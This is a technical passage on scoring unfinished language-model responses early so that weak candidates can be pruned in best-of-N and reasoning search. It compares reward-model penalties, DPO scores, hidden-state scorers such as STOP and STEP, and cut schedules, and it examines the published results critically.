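The lookahead penalty pulls every early score towards the final one. It uses squared error because the guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean. Suppose half the continuations of an opening finish with a score of 8 and half with a score of 2. Guessing the mean, 5, gives an average squared error of 9, while guessing 8 gives 18.

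The smoothness penalty pulls each score towards the score one token later. The second-to-last score becomes a prediction of the last, the score before it becomes a prediction of the second-to-last, and so on back to the start, so each score again settles on an average of what might follow. The penalty also reduces noise, because most tokens are filler that should barely change the score.

These penalties match the two standard ways of training a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the total reward an agent can expect from its current position. In a chess program, it estimates the chance of winning from the current board. An unfinished response is like a position in an unfinished game because the reward arrives only at the end. Monte Carlo learning compares each estimate with the final result, as the lookahead penalty does. Temporal-difference learning compares each estimate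 with the one a step later, as the smoothness penalty does.

Both penalties treat the later score as a fixed target, so training moves the earlier score towards it. Nikulkov reports that this protects accuracy on finished responses, but the published figures suggest the opposite when the lookahead penalty is strong. With a lookahead weight of 1, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 72.8% with fixed targets and to 83.8% without them. The main experiments used much smaller weights, 0.01 for lookahead and 0.1 for smoothness.

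The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred response from a pair when it scored only the first half of each response, and when it scored the whole response. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Base model | Half, standard training | Half, with both penalties | Whole, standard training | Whole, with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
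| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The penalties greatly improved most models' judgement of half-responses and hardly changed their judgement of whole ones. The half-responses evidently already contained the information needed to judge them, but standard training had not taught the models to use it.

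A team shouldn't expect 88.9% from its own system, though, because these pairs come from Skywork, a preference dataset on which even standard models do very well. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, which has human preferences between chat responses, a standard model trained and tested on the same data picked the preferred response only 72.2% of the time from whole responses and 53.3% from half-responses. Training with the two penalties raised the half-response accuracy to 66.1%. A model trained with the penalties on Skywork and tested on Helpful-Harmless scored 58.0%.

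The earlier formulas use a score's validity, which is a correlation, so these percentages have to be converted. In the normal model, a score that picks the better of two random candidates with probability A has a validity of sin(π(A − ½)), with the angle in radians. So 53.3% corresponds to a validity of 0.10, 66.1% to 0.48 and 88.9% to 0.94. A validity of 0.94 is far too high to expect among 64 attempts by one model at one prompt, because those attempts will usually differ less than the two responses in a Skywork pair.

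The test also cut each response at half its own length. A live system can't do this because the final length isn't known yet, so it has to cut at a fixed number of tokens or at some visible break. If people tend to prefer longer or shorter answers, the length of the half-response could have helped the reward model predict their preferences in the test, but it would not be available in live use.

Nikulkov also checked whether the early scores were true expected values of the final scores. If they were, the remaining error (the final score minus the early score) would be uncorrelated with the early score. The correlation was positive, so the early scores were too conservative, and openings with high scores tended to finish even higher than predicted. This may do little harm when there is a single cut, because stretching all the scores by the same factor leaves their ranking unchanged. It matters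 more when a system drops every candidate below a fixed score or compares openings of different lengths.

### Using a preference-trained language model as the early scorer

A team may already have another source of early scores in a language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs but no separate reward model. This training makes the tokens that the preferences favour more probable. To score an opening, the team divides each token's probability after training by its probability before, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. In theory, this sum equals the value of the opening minus the value of the bare prompt. The prompt's value is the same for every candidate, so the sum should rank openings by their value.

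Qiu and colleagues used a version of the DPO score that gives more weight to early tokens. Their tree search started 128 openings, kept the best quarter and generated four continuations of each, then repeated this until the responses were complete. GPT-4 compared the results with those of full best-of-128, which generates the same number of tokens. At a length of 384 tokens, the tree search won 52% of comparisons when an ordinary reward model scored the openings and 62% when the DPO score was used.

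Some of the advantage could come from the DPO score being better at ranking finished responses. This seems likely at 192 tokens, where best-of-N with a DPO score and no early screening won 65% of comparisons, about the same as the tree search. At 384 tokens it won only 51%, so early screening seems to have helped at that length. The tree search's advantage disappeared at 768 tokens with one DPO model and shrank to a 58% win rate with another. Qiu and colleagues add that the score can compare only openings of the same length and depends on a well-trained DPO model.

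Nikulkov tested a similar DPO-style score, which picked the preferred response from half-responses 74% to 80% of the time across the same seven base models. It beat the two penalties on the 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B Qwen models. It was worse than the penalties on whole responses, at 78% to 84%, but this doesn't matter if a different model provides the final score. It may be the better choice for a small early scorer.

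### Why one study found much higher correlations

In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic about using existing reward models on unfinished text. They scored responses to 50 Helpful-Harmless prompts every 32 tokens, up to a limit of 128. The Pearson correlation between early and final scores was 0.51 after 32 tokens and 0.97 after 96. Over the same span, the share of response pairs that the early and final scores put in the same order rose from 71% to 92% (Kendall's τ of 0.42 and 0.84).

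They call their scorer a process reward model, but describe it as a general-purpose model fine-tuned on human preferences. That description doesn't explain why it did so well when Nikulkov's standard models performed close to chance.

Part of the answer is that Quamar and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, compared early scores with the same model's later scores, not with recorded preferences. Suppose an early score agrees with the final score on 71% of pairs, and the final score agrees with the human on 72%, as a standard model did on Helpful-Harmless. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the early score will agree with the human on roughly 59% of pairs (0.71 × 0.72 + 0.29 × 0.28). The standard model actually scored 53%, so the different target could explain about two-thirds of the gap between 71% and 53%. It explains much less on Skywork, where the same calculation predicts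 68% for Llama 3.1 8B but the observed figure was 51%.

The way a system presents the unfinished response may account for some of the remaining difference. Nikulkov read the score at a token in the middle of the response. A standard reward model is trained to score a response at its end marker, so its output at an ordinary token may mean very little. Quamar and colleagues used DeBERTa, a type of model that normally reads a whole passage before producing one score from a fixed position, so it would receive an unfinished response in the same format as a finished one. A team with a standard reward model can imitate this by adding the end marker to the unfinished response before scoring it. The model will then score the text as if it were a complete answer, which is not quite what the team needs to measure but is closer to the model's training.

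The correlations may also reflect differences between prompts. Quamar and colleagues do not say whether they calculated them separately for each prompt or pooled all the responses, and pooling could raise them considerably. For example, if the prompt accounts for half the variance in both the early and late scores, and its contribution is the same in each, a pooled correlation of 0.51 would correspond to a correlation of only 0.02 among responses to the same prompt. That would fit the near-zero result from *TreeBoN*.

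The third block ends at 96 tokens, three-quarters of the maximum length. Any response that finished before then would have identical early and final scores. Other responses would have hit the 128-token limit, so their "final" scores were also for unfinished text. A correlation of 0.97 at this point is therefore not very surprising, and cutting a response there can save at most a quarter of the tokens.

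The scorer still helped when Quamar and colleagues used it to choose each block in turn, trying more options for the early blocks than the later ones. With Llama 3.1 8B on Helpful-Harmless prompts, the blockwise method won 78% of comparisons against ordinary single responses, as judged by GPT-4.1, while best-of-30 won 69% with the same number of generated tokens. The blockwise method did better with all eight language models on that dataset. Early scores from an existing reward model can therefore help when responses are short and the opening largely decides whether they are harmful.

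A team considering an existing reward model should test it on its own candidates, comparing them within each prompt, with and without the end marker. The pilot described earlier already produces the data needed, so the only extra work is scoring the same openings a second time.

### Four signals for long reasoning

Long reasoning is harder to judge early, because a response may follow an approach for thousands of tokens before it becomes clear whether it will work. A reward model trained on general preferences helps little here. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, Nikulkov's method scored 23.7 out of 100 after training on general preferences and 44.9 after training on mathematics. A process reward model of similar size, trained on labels for each step, scored 73.5.

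Finding mistakes is still not the same as predicting success. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, tested prediction more directly. They started 64 solutions to each problem, stopped them at 2,048 tokens, kept 8 and measured how many of those 8 reached the correct answer. Random choice would leave the average accuracy unchanged, so any useful signal should raise it. They compared four signals:

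- **Text similarity** drops solutions that closely resemble others.
- **An external process reward model** reads the text of each solution and scores it.
- **Confidence** uses the probabilities that the language model gave to its own tokens.
- **STOP**, their own method, adds a small trained module that reads the language model's internal state.

The table gives the average accuracy of the surviving solutions. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions.

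| Language model and test | No cut | Similarity | External model | Confidence | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.1% | 26.3% | 32.5% | 32.9% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B, AIME 2025 | 39.7% | 35.4% | 39.2% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 8B, HMMT 2025 | 51.0% | 50.0% | 50.8% | 51.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 48.1% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | 65.6% | 66.4% | not tested | 68.4% | 77.5% |

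On HMMT 2025 with GPT-OSS-20B, every signal except STOP did worse than cutting no responses. Across all results, similarity did worse in 11 of 20 cases, the external model in 8 of 16 and confidence in 6 of 20. STOP improved accuracy in all 20.

Many of the small differences could be due to chance. Each mathematics figure comes from 8 solutions to each of 30 problems, or 240 answers. If the variance of correctness within a problem averages 0.1, a random cut would typically move the result by about 2 percentage points. The external model's 45.4% on HMMT is therefore only weak evidence that it lowered accuracy, but it is also no reason to use the model. STOP's gain of almost 8 points in the first row is much harder to attribute to chance, and the GPQA result is clearer still because it comes from over 1,500 answers.

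Similarity between responses doesn't measure their quality. Correct solutions to a mathematical problem often share steps, so a rule that removes near-duplicates can remove correct solutions. Such a rule may still help a system that needs variety.

Even STOP's validity appears low at this point. Keeping the top 8 of 64 has a selection intensity of about 1.6. With the same assumed variance, STOP's gain on AIME 2024 corresponds to a validity of roughly 0.15, and the external model's gain to about 0.05. These solutions averaged 12,000 tokens, so the cut came a sixth of the way through. GPT-OSS-20B's answers to GPQA averaged 4,300 tokens, so the same cut came almost halfway through, which may help explain the larger gain on GPQA.

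### How STOP learns from sampled continuations

STOP learns to predict the probability that an opening will lead to a correct answer. To create the training labels, Bi and colleagues took openings of 2,048 tokens, had the same language model continue each one 32 times, and used the fraction of correct answers as the label. An opening with 24 successes gets a label of 0.75. Each label thus estimates the opening's true quality, using continuations from the model that will continue it in practice. A reward model trained on preference data learns instead from whatever continuations that data contains.

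The problems came from about 1,000 older AIME questions and the part of GPQA outside the Diamond set. Bi and colleagues removed any problem that the model solved more than 28 times out of 32 or fewer than 4, because nearly all openings for such a problem lead to the same result. They left the language model unchanged. At the cut, the system adds a few special tokens to each opening, switches on a small set of extra weights and reads the predicted probability of success.

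Replacing the 32 continuations with one lowered the survivors' accuracy from 36.7% to 35.4% on AIME 2024 and from 41.7% to 40.8% on GPQA. The averages without a cut were 30.1% and 33.1%, so a single continuation kept more than four-fifths of the gain on both benchmarks. When each AIME answer was chosen by a vote among the survivors, accuracy fell more, from 53.3% to 46.7%, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30. A team with limited computation could reasonably start with one continuation per opening, or use a few continuations on more openings.

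Part of STOP's advantage over the external model also comes from its labels. Bi and colleagues retrained the external model on the same labels, which improved it in 11 of 16 comparisons. With the 1.5B language model, the retrained model then achieved about two-thirds of STOP's average gain on four mathematics competitions. With GPT-OSS-20B, it gave no average gain, while STOP gained more than 3 points. This may be because a 7B model can't judge a stronger model's work from the text alone, but the experiment doesn't rule out other differences between the two language models as the cause.

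Bi and colleagues also offer a formula for how many candidates to keep. If the retention rate is γ,

1/γ = 11,700 × C^0.46 × P^0.40 / L^4.55

where C is the total token budget, P the length of the opening and L the typical length of a full response, all in units of 1,024 tokens. With a budget of 158,000 tokens, openings of 2,048 and responses of about 8,650, they recommend keeping about 10%. With a budget of 275,000, openings of about 3,000 and responses of about 12,000, the figure is about 30%.

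The general advice to keep a smaller share of candidates when the budget is larger or the openings are longer is sensible, but the effect of response length is much less certain. Bi and colleagues fitted the formula to one language model on two tests, AIME and GPQA, so the fit can't separate the effect of length from that of any other difference between the tests. The formula also quickly gives impossible results outside the range it was fitted to. With a budget of 300,000 tokens and openings of 2,048, it gives a share of one third when responses average 11,950 tokens, but nearly eight times the starting number of candidates when responses are twice as long.

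### A smaller scorer that reads hidden states

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a much simpler scorer, STEP, in *Hidden States as Early Signals*. As a language model generates each token, it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. STEP feeds the hidden state from the end of each reasoning step to a two-layer neural network, which estimates the chance that the solution is correct. The candidate's score is the average of these estimates so far.

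The training data consisted of 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect solutions to older HMMT problems. Each step received the label 1 if its solution was correct and 0 if it was incorrect. Liang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a failed solution can contain many good steps. This is less of a problem for early screening, because a step that leads to success 70% of the time will receive the label 1 in about 70% of similar cases, so a model trained on enough of them will learn roughly the right probability. The labels are equivalent to STOP's labels computed from a single continuation.

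A more serious risk is that the scorer learns to recognise hard problems. Liang and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect solutions across the whole training set, not within each problem, so a scorer could do well in training by giving low scores to every solution to a hard problem. They tested for this by generating 256 solutions to each problem and checking how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one for the same problem. STEP did better than token confidence from the early steps onwards, and its accuracy improved as it was given more of the solution.

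They also compared STEP with the 7B process reward model that Bi and colleagues had used. Both scored the same 64 finished solutions, and the scores were used to weight a vote on the answer. On HMMT 2025 with Qwen3 4B, the weighted vote was right 71.7% of the time with STEP and 67.5% with the process reward model, while an unweighted vote was right 65.0% of the time. STEP also did better in the other five comparisons. This is good evidence about how well STEP scores finished solutions, but its advantage might be different on unfinished ones.

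When Bi and colleagues removed STOP's extra weights and left only a linear classifier on the internal state, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 36.7% to 31.7%, close to the 30.1% with no responses cut. It is therefore not obvious that a network as simple as STEP's should be enough. STEP adds a second layer and averages over many steps, and either could explain its better performance. Neither paper compares the two scorers directly. A team could try the small network first, since it needs little compute, and build something like STOP if the results are poor.

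### What each score costs

The resources listed in the table below for building each score are for the model sizes each study used, and would increase with a larger language model.

| Early score | Cost to build | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | None | One reading of each opening |
| Reward model trained on openings | 1.5 to 2 hours on four RTX 6000 processors | Same as an existing reward model |
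| Temporally coherent reward model | One pass through about 72,000 preference pairs, on eight H100 processors | Same as an existing reward model |
| DPO score | None if a suitable DPO model exists | One reading by the DPO model, plus probabilities from the original model |
| Token confidence | None | Almost nothing, since the probabilities already exist |
| STOP | 38 to 76 hours on eight H100s to make the labels, then training | 0.20 seconds for 16 openings |
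| STEP | Thousands of checked solutions, then a very small training run | Less than a millionth of the generation cost per step |

The computation needed to score an opening depends mainly on the size of the reward model. In one experiment by Rashid and colleagues, the reward model was about a twentieth the size of the language model, so scoring an opening once would add roughly 5% to the computation needed to generate it. A reward model as large as the language model could require nearly as much computation as the generation itself, although scoring is faster because the processor can handle many tokens at once.

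Bi and colleagues measured this speed for 16 openings of 2,048 tokens from a 7B model. The external process reward model took 1.13 seconds and STOP took 0.20. The whole run lasted about 34 seconds with either, because generation took up nearly all of it. The external model's main drawback is that it requires enough memory to load a second 7B model. Text similarity took 0.38 seconds to calculate, but it interrupted generation so often that the run lasted 41 seconds.

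If the same reward model provides both scores, it may not have to process the openings twice. Many reward models process text from left to right and can store their computation for the first 100 tokens, then reuse it to score the full response. In the 64-to-16 example, the reward model would then process exactly as many tokens as in full best-of-28. Without storage, it would process 14% more.

STOP and STEP need access to the language model's internal state, which a team that buys its responses through a commercial service normally doesn't have. Each is also trained for one language model, so replacing that model requires new labels and retraining. An external scorer can still run after such a change, though its validity may change.

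## Deciding when to cut and how many candidates to keep

A team using early scores has to decide when to apply them and how many candidates to drop. Waiting makes the scores more accurate but leaves less computation to save. One published procedure drops candidates whenever the processor's memory fills up. Another drops them after a fixed number of tokens in each step of a solution.

### Cutting when memory is full

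Speculative Rejection, the 2024 method of Sun and colleagues, is the memory-based procedure. While a language model generates a response, the processor stores intermediate results for every token so far. Memory use therefore grows as the responses get longer, and an ordinary best-of-N run leaves most of the memory empty at the start. Speculative Rejection fills it with extra candidates:

1. Start far more candidates than the processor has room to finish, for example 5,000.
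2. Generate until memory is nearly full.
3. Score every candidate with the reward model, whether or not it has finished.
4. Find the score that separates the lowest-scoring share, α, from the rest, and stop the unfinished candidates below it.
5. Continue with the others, cut again each time memory fills, and return the finished response with the highest final score.

Suppose memory holds 240,000 tokens, enough for 120 responses of 2,000 tokens, and the system starts 4,800 candidates with α at 0.5. Memory first fills when each candidate has 50 tokens, and the system cuts half of them. The remaining 2,400 fill it again at 100 tokens, the next 1,200 at 200, and so on until 75 candidates run to the end. The system generates 870,000 tokens in total, compared with 9.6 million for finishing all 4,800.

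After the first cut, each round up to the last one adds 120,000 new tokens. This resembles sequential halving, a classic way to find the best of many options from noisy measurements. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes sequential halving as spending an equal share of the measurement budget on each round and then discarding half the options. The analogy is loose because adding tokens changes a response, whereas measuring an option again leaves it the same.

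One weakness of this schedule is that its first cut drops half the candidates after 50 tokens, or 2.5% of the full length, when the reward model has very little text to judge. Another is that the timing depends on the hardware. With twice the memory and the same number of candidates, every cut would come at twice the length, so the same software could select different responses on different machines. To reproduce a result, an auditor would need to know which processor generated it.

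A smaller α gives higher final scores, because each cut removes only the clearly weak candidates, but it makes the run slightly slower. Even the best fixed α will be wrong for some prompts. In the 1,000-candidate example from the first section, the perfect threshold at token 256 was a score of 2.92, which would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That threshold can't be known in advance or taken from another prompt.

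A cutoff based on rank carries over to other prompts more easily than one based on score. To save 85.5% of the tokens, the threshold must have removed roughly that share of the candidates or more, so the eventual winner was probably in the top 15% at token 256. It would easily have survived a rule that dropped the bottom half of the pool. On another prompt, the eventual winner might rank in the bottom half at that point and be lost. Sun and colleagues suggested varying α by prompt and training reward models to predict final scores, but left both to later work. Nikulkov has since trained such reward models.

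STEP, by Liang and colleagues, also makes cuts when memory fills, but it drops only the lowest-scoring candidate each time. The aim was to reduce waiting. When an ordinary system runs out of memory, it suspends some responses and later rebuilds their stored results, which took about 40% of the total time in one test. With an 8B model on AIME 2025, finishing 64 solutions took 2,259 seconds per problem, while STEP took 891. DeepConf, which stops solutions when the language model's confidence falls too low, generated fewer tokens than STEP (916,000 against 990,000) but took 1,475 seconds. A team that cares about speed should therefore measure it directly, because token counts can be misleading.

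### When a staged method beats the one it imitates

Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare each method's outputs with those of full best-of-120, the largest full run that fitted on one of their processors. A win rate of 50% means a method did as well as best-of-120. The last row adjusts for GPT-4-Turbo's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
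|---|---|---|---|
| Full best-of-1,920 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| Full best-of-3,840 | 76.1% | 59.2% | 53.4% |
| Speculative Rejection, α = 0.5 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |
| Speculative Rejection, adjusted for length | 73.3% | 77.9% | 58.8% |

Speculative Rejection did worse than full best-of-1,920 on Mistral-7B but beat full best-of-3,840 by 14 points on Llama-3-8B. The second result is strange because the method is designed to approximate best-of-N.

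Chance could explain some of these differences. Each win rate comes from 100 prompts, and Sun and colleagues give no error bars. If two win rates were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The 6-point deficit on Mistral-7B is therefore weak evidence of a loss, while the 14-point lead on Llama-3-8B is about twice the standard error.

A larger starting pool explains very little. In the normal model, going from 3,840 candidates to 5,000 raises the expected maximum only from 3.61 to 3.68 standard deviations, even without any losses from the cuts.

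The early cuts might also remove responses that the final score overrates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses cases in which wrong answers have a lower average reward than correct ones but a wider spread, so the highest scores in a large pool tend to belong to wrong answers. If those answers also start badly, an early cut would help. However, the same reward model provided both the early and final scores here, so the early score is less likely to add information.

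Length may also contribute. Adjusting for length raises Speculative Rejection's win rate on all three models, which suggests that its outputs were usually shorter than those of best-of-120. Llama-3-8B is a base model, meaning it was not trained to follow instructions, and base models often ramble after answering. A procedure that favours short, finished responses would remove some of that text. But Mistral-7B is also a base model, and Speculative Rejection had no such advantage there.

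Another of their experiments suggests that the two methods may also have differed in how they generated text. Sun and colleagues replaced the reward model with the average log probability the language model gave its own tokens, and reported the results as perplexity (lower is better). On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, full best-of-3,840 reached 2.318 and Speculative Rejection reached 1.887. Doubling the best-of-N pool from 1,920 to 3,840 candidates had lowered perplexity only from 2.449 to 2.318. At the rate of improvement across pool sizes, full best-of-N would need roughly 60,000 to 120,000 candidates to reach 1.887. Speculative Rejection didn't start nearly that many, so selection alone can't explain its lead. It ran on the team's own generation software, while best-of-N ran on a standard library, and a difference in settings could also have affected the win rates.

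A team can avoid this uncertainty by generating one pool of complete responses and applying both selection methods to it. The staged method then can't beat full best-of-N on the final score, and any lead it has in true quality must come from selection.

### Responses that finish early

Once a response finishes, Speculative Rejection compares its final score with the partial scores of unfinished responses at every later cut. These two kinds of score measure different things. In the bank-hacking example, the better response scored 2.92 after its opening and 8.19 at the end. If finishing usually raises the score, a short finished response will outrank a longer one that is equally good so far.

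The effect on long responses can be large. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates have finished, all with scores in the top half. With α at 0.5, they fill 30 of the 50 places above the threshold. Only 20 of the 70 unfinished candidates continue, so the system keeps 29% of them instead of the intended 50%. Dropping a finished response would save no generation, so there is no reason to count it toward the 50 places.

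*Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by setting finished answers aside before each cut. The method starts 32 solutions to each question and ranks only the unfinished ones, by how often they contain hesitant words such as "Wait" and "perhaps". The final answer is the most common one among the finished solutions. On average, only 3.1 solutions are still running by the last cut, but 19.7 count toward the final answer, compared with 8.4 when finished answers are not set aside.

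The benefit of protecting finished answers depends on how severe the cuts are. On difficult mathematics problems, voting over all 32 solutions was right 75.0% of the time. When each cut kept two-thirds of the unfinished solutions, accuracy stayed at 75.0% with or without protection. When each cut kept only a third, accuracy was 71.1% with protection and 67.5% without it.

A system that returns one response can do the same thing by saving every finished response for the final choice and applying the retention rate only to the unfinished ones. Otherwise the cut can favour short answers even if neither the reward model nor the users do.

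### Cutting inside a reasoning step

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, published in August 2025, applies early cuts to beam search, which builds several solutions one step at a time. In ordinary beam search, the language model writes the next step of every solution, a process reward model scores the completed steps, and the system keeps the highest-scoring quarter of the solutions. It then continues each in four different ways, restoring the original number.

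The early version pauses each step after 32, 64 or 128 tokens. The process reward model scores each unfinished step, the system drops three-quarters of the solutions, and the language model finishes the step only for the rest. Each remaining solution then branches into four as before, and the cycle repeats.

*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) replaces the solutions it drops, unlike plain best-of-N with a cut. It uses the freed computation to generate new branches from high-scoring openings. These branches share most of their text with an existing candidate, so they restore less variety than the same number of fresh starts would.

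The paper reports that early rejection reduces computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with a 7B reward model, without lowering accuracy. Its detailed results are less favourable. These are for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with 64 solutions at a time:

| Point of cut within each step | Llama-3.2-3B accuracy | Computation | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of step (ordinary beam search) | 51.4% | 100% | 58.8% | 100% |
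| 32 tokens | 47.2% | 94% | 55.6% | 66% |
| 64 tokens | 51.2% | 91% | 59.3% | 49% |
| 128 tokens | 51.3% | 69% | 66.1% | 36% |

Cutting at 32 tokens lowered Llama's accuracy by four points and saved only 6% of the computation. Across all the paper's combinations of model, test and pool size, the 32-token cut lowered accuracy in 32 of 40. At 64 tokens, early rejection raised Qwen's accuracy in all 15 comparisons on the MATH-500 and SAT-MATH tests, but lowered Llama's in all 15. Llama's accuracy fell by about 2 to 5 points with 4 or 8 solutions at a time, but usually by less than one point with 16 or more.

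Later cuts used less compute and were more accurate, even though every dropped solution had generated more tokens first. The paper's explanation is that weak solutions that survive a cut often run long, so better selection saves more compute than the extra tokens use. Cutting later didn't always help, though. With a smaller 1.5B reward model on SAT-MATH, Llama scored 1 or 2 points below ordinary beam search when the cut came at 64 tokens, and 5 to 8 points below when it came at 128.

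The paper justifies its early cuts with a correlation of 0.78 between scores at 32 tokens and scores at the end of the current reasoning step, rising above 0.9 at 64 tokens. A step is often only a few dozen tokens long, so the first 32 tokens may be most of the step but only a tiny part of the solution. The correlation is therefore little evidence of whether the whole solution will be right, and it can't be used as ρ(Z,X) in the earlier formulas.

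### The square-root rule

The paper also offers a simple rule for how quickly a score becomes informative. Suppose each token adds a random amount to the score, independently of the others and with the same variance σ². Write t for the number of tokens so far and L for the total. The early score Z is the sum of the first t amounts, and the final score X is Z plus the amounts still to come. Because the later tokens are independent of Z, the covariance of Z and X is simply the variance of Z:

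correlation = tσ² / √(tσ² × Lσ²) = √(t/L)

The score after a quarter of the response has a correlation of 0.5 with the final score, and reaching 0.8 takes 64% of the response. In a 600-token solution made of ten 60-token steps, the score after 32 tokens has a correlation of 0.73 with the score at the end of the first step, but only 0.23 with the score at the end of the solution.

Real reward models don't add up independent token scores. They read the text as a whole, and a single wrong turn can decide the result. The rule also assumes that all candidates have the same length. It is still a useful starting point, so it is worth comparing with measurements:

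- Halfway through a step, the rule predicts a correlation of 0.71. The paper's two reward models reached about 0.79 and 0.85 (R² of 0.63 and 0.72).
- Doubling the text should multiply the correlation by 1.41. From 0.78 at 32 tokens, this would give an impossible 1.10 at 64. Many steps had probably ended by then, in which case the "early" score was already the final one.
- In the chat responses discussed in the previous section, Quamar and colleagues found 0.51 at a quarter of the maximum length, almost exactly as predicted. Qiu and colleagues found almost none at a third, where the rule gives 0.58.

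Higher correlations are what one would expect if some candidates are better throughout. Let s be the share of the variance in final scores that comes from such lasting differences, and f the fraction generated so far. The same calculation then gives

correlation = √( f / (1 − s(1 − f)) )

When s is zero, this formula reduces to the square-root rule. The two correlations measured halfway through a step imply that s is about 0.41 and 0.61. If s is 0.61, a tenth of the text would give a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.32 under the square-root rule. A team can estimate s from a pilot at one cut point, then check whether that value correctly predicts the correlation at another. If the correlation stays near zero until late in the response, as Qiu and colleagues' result suggests it sometimes does, neither formula fits, and early cuts are close to random.

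### What the error bound can promise

The paper extends the two-candidate bound from an earlier section to N candidates. It takes Δ as the gap in expected early score between the best candidate and its closest rival, takes σ as the noise in each candidate's score, and multiplies by the number of rivals:

chance of dropping the best candidate ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−Δ²/4σ²)

With 64 candidates and a lead of four noise units, this bound is 63 × 0.018, or 1.15, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only when the lead exceeds 4.07 noise units, and guaranteeing an error probability below 5% takes a lead of about 5.3.

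A lead of 4.07 noise units is rare in a big pool, because adding candidates brings the best two closer together. In a normal distribution, the best of 4 draws leads the runner-up by 0.73 standard deviations on average, the best of 16 by 0.48, and the best of 64 by 0.38. For a lead of 0.38 to equal 4.07 noise units, the noise would have to be less than a tenth of the spread between candidates. A score that accurate would have a correlation above 0.99 with the candidates' expected scores.

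The bound also greatly overstates the risk of mild cuts, because it limits the chance that even one rival overtakes the best candidate. A cut from 64 to 16 drops the best candidate only if at least 16 rivals overtake it. The formula doesn't include the retention rate, so it gives the same result for keeping 32 candidates as for keeping one. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the bound gave no guarantee, although the best candidate had an 81% chance of surviving.

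The bound and the square-root rule are also in tension. The bound requires the best candidate to have a lasting lead, but when candidates differ in that way, their early and final scores correlate more strongly than the rule predicts. Without such differences, the rule can hold exactly, but the expected lead is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. A simulation using correlations from a pilot estimates the risk much better than either.

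### Early or late, one cut or several

The square-root rule lets us compare schedules that generate about the same number of tokens. Each plan below generates about 11,200 tokens, as in the 64-to-16 example, with full responses of 400 tokens. The expected final scores use the same approximations as before, so differences of 0.01 are not meaningful.

| Plan | Correlation at each cut | Expected final score |
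|---|---|---|
| Finish 28 candidates, no cut | none | 2.01 |
| 64 to 23 at 50 tokens | 0.35 | 2.21 |
| 128 to 14 at 50 tokens | 0.35 | 2.22 |
| 64 to 16 at 100 tokens | 0.50 | 2.23 |
| 64 to 6 at 150 tokens | 0.61 | 2.12 |
| 96 to 32 at 50 tokens, then to 13 at 150 | 0.35, then 0.61 | 2.30 |

A single cut works about equally well anywhere between an eighth and a quarter of the response's length. A later cut uses a better score, but reaching it takes so much compute that only six candidates can be finished. Two cuts work better than any single cut. The first uses the weak score at 50 tokens to remove the worst openings with little compute, and the second uses the better score at 150 tokens to choose among the 32 candidates left from a larger starting pool.

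The two-cut plan's advantage is only about 0.07 standard deviations, so practical problems could erase it. The second cut requires another round of scoring, and some systems have to pause generation for it. If the real correlation at 50 tokens is much lower than 0.35, the extra candidates are mostly wasted. A team that doesn't trust its earliest scores should start with one moderate cut.

Park and colleagues provide the most thorough experimental test of the timing and depth of cuts. They generated 32 complete solutions to each of 600 mathematics problems with each of six models, then tried 340 schedules on the same solutions. The table shows twelve schedules of three cuts, with the change in the number of correct answers out of 3,600. Voting over all 32 solutions gave 3,397 correct answers.

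| Cuts at (thousands of tokens) | Keep 50% each time | Keep 67% | Keep 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 and 12 | −17 | +1 | +3 |
| 6, 10 and 14 | −8 | +4 | +6 |
| 6, 11 and 16 | +2 | +7 | +2 |
| 8, 12 and 16 | −2 | +4 | +5 |

Severe cuts that started early did the most damage. With gentler cuts, the timing made little difference, and the small gains could all be due to chance. In the schedule that Park and colleagues chose (the second row, keeping 67%), pruning corrected 12 answers and spoiled 8, a net gain of four that could easily be due to chance.

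These results suggest that gentle cuts do little harm, but they are weaker evidence that the score is good. When the system protected finished answers, dropping unfinished solutions at random gave an accuracy of 94.38%, compared with 94.47% for the hesitation score. A vote can still pick the correct answer after many correct solutions are dropped, as long as that answer remains the most common. This does not apply to a system that returns only the highest-scoring response. The problems were also mostly easy, with 500 of the 600 coming from MATH-500.

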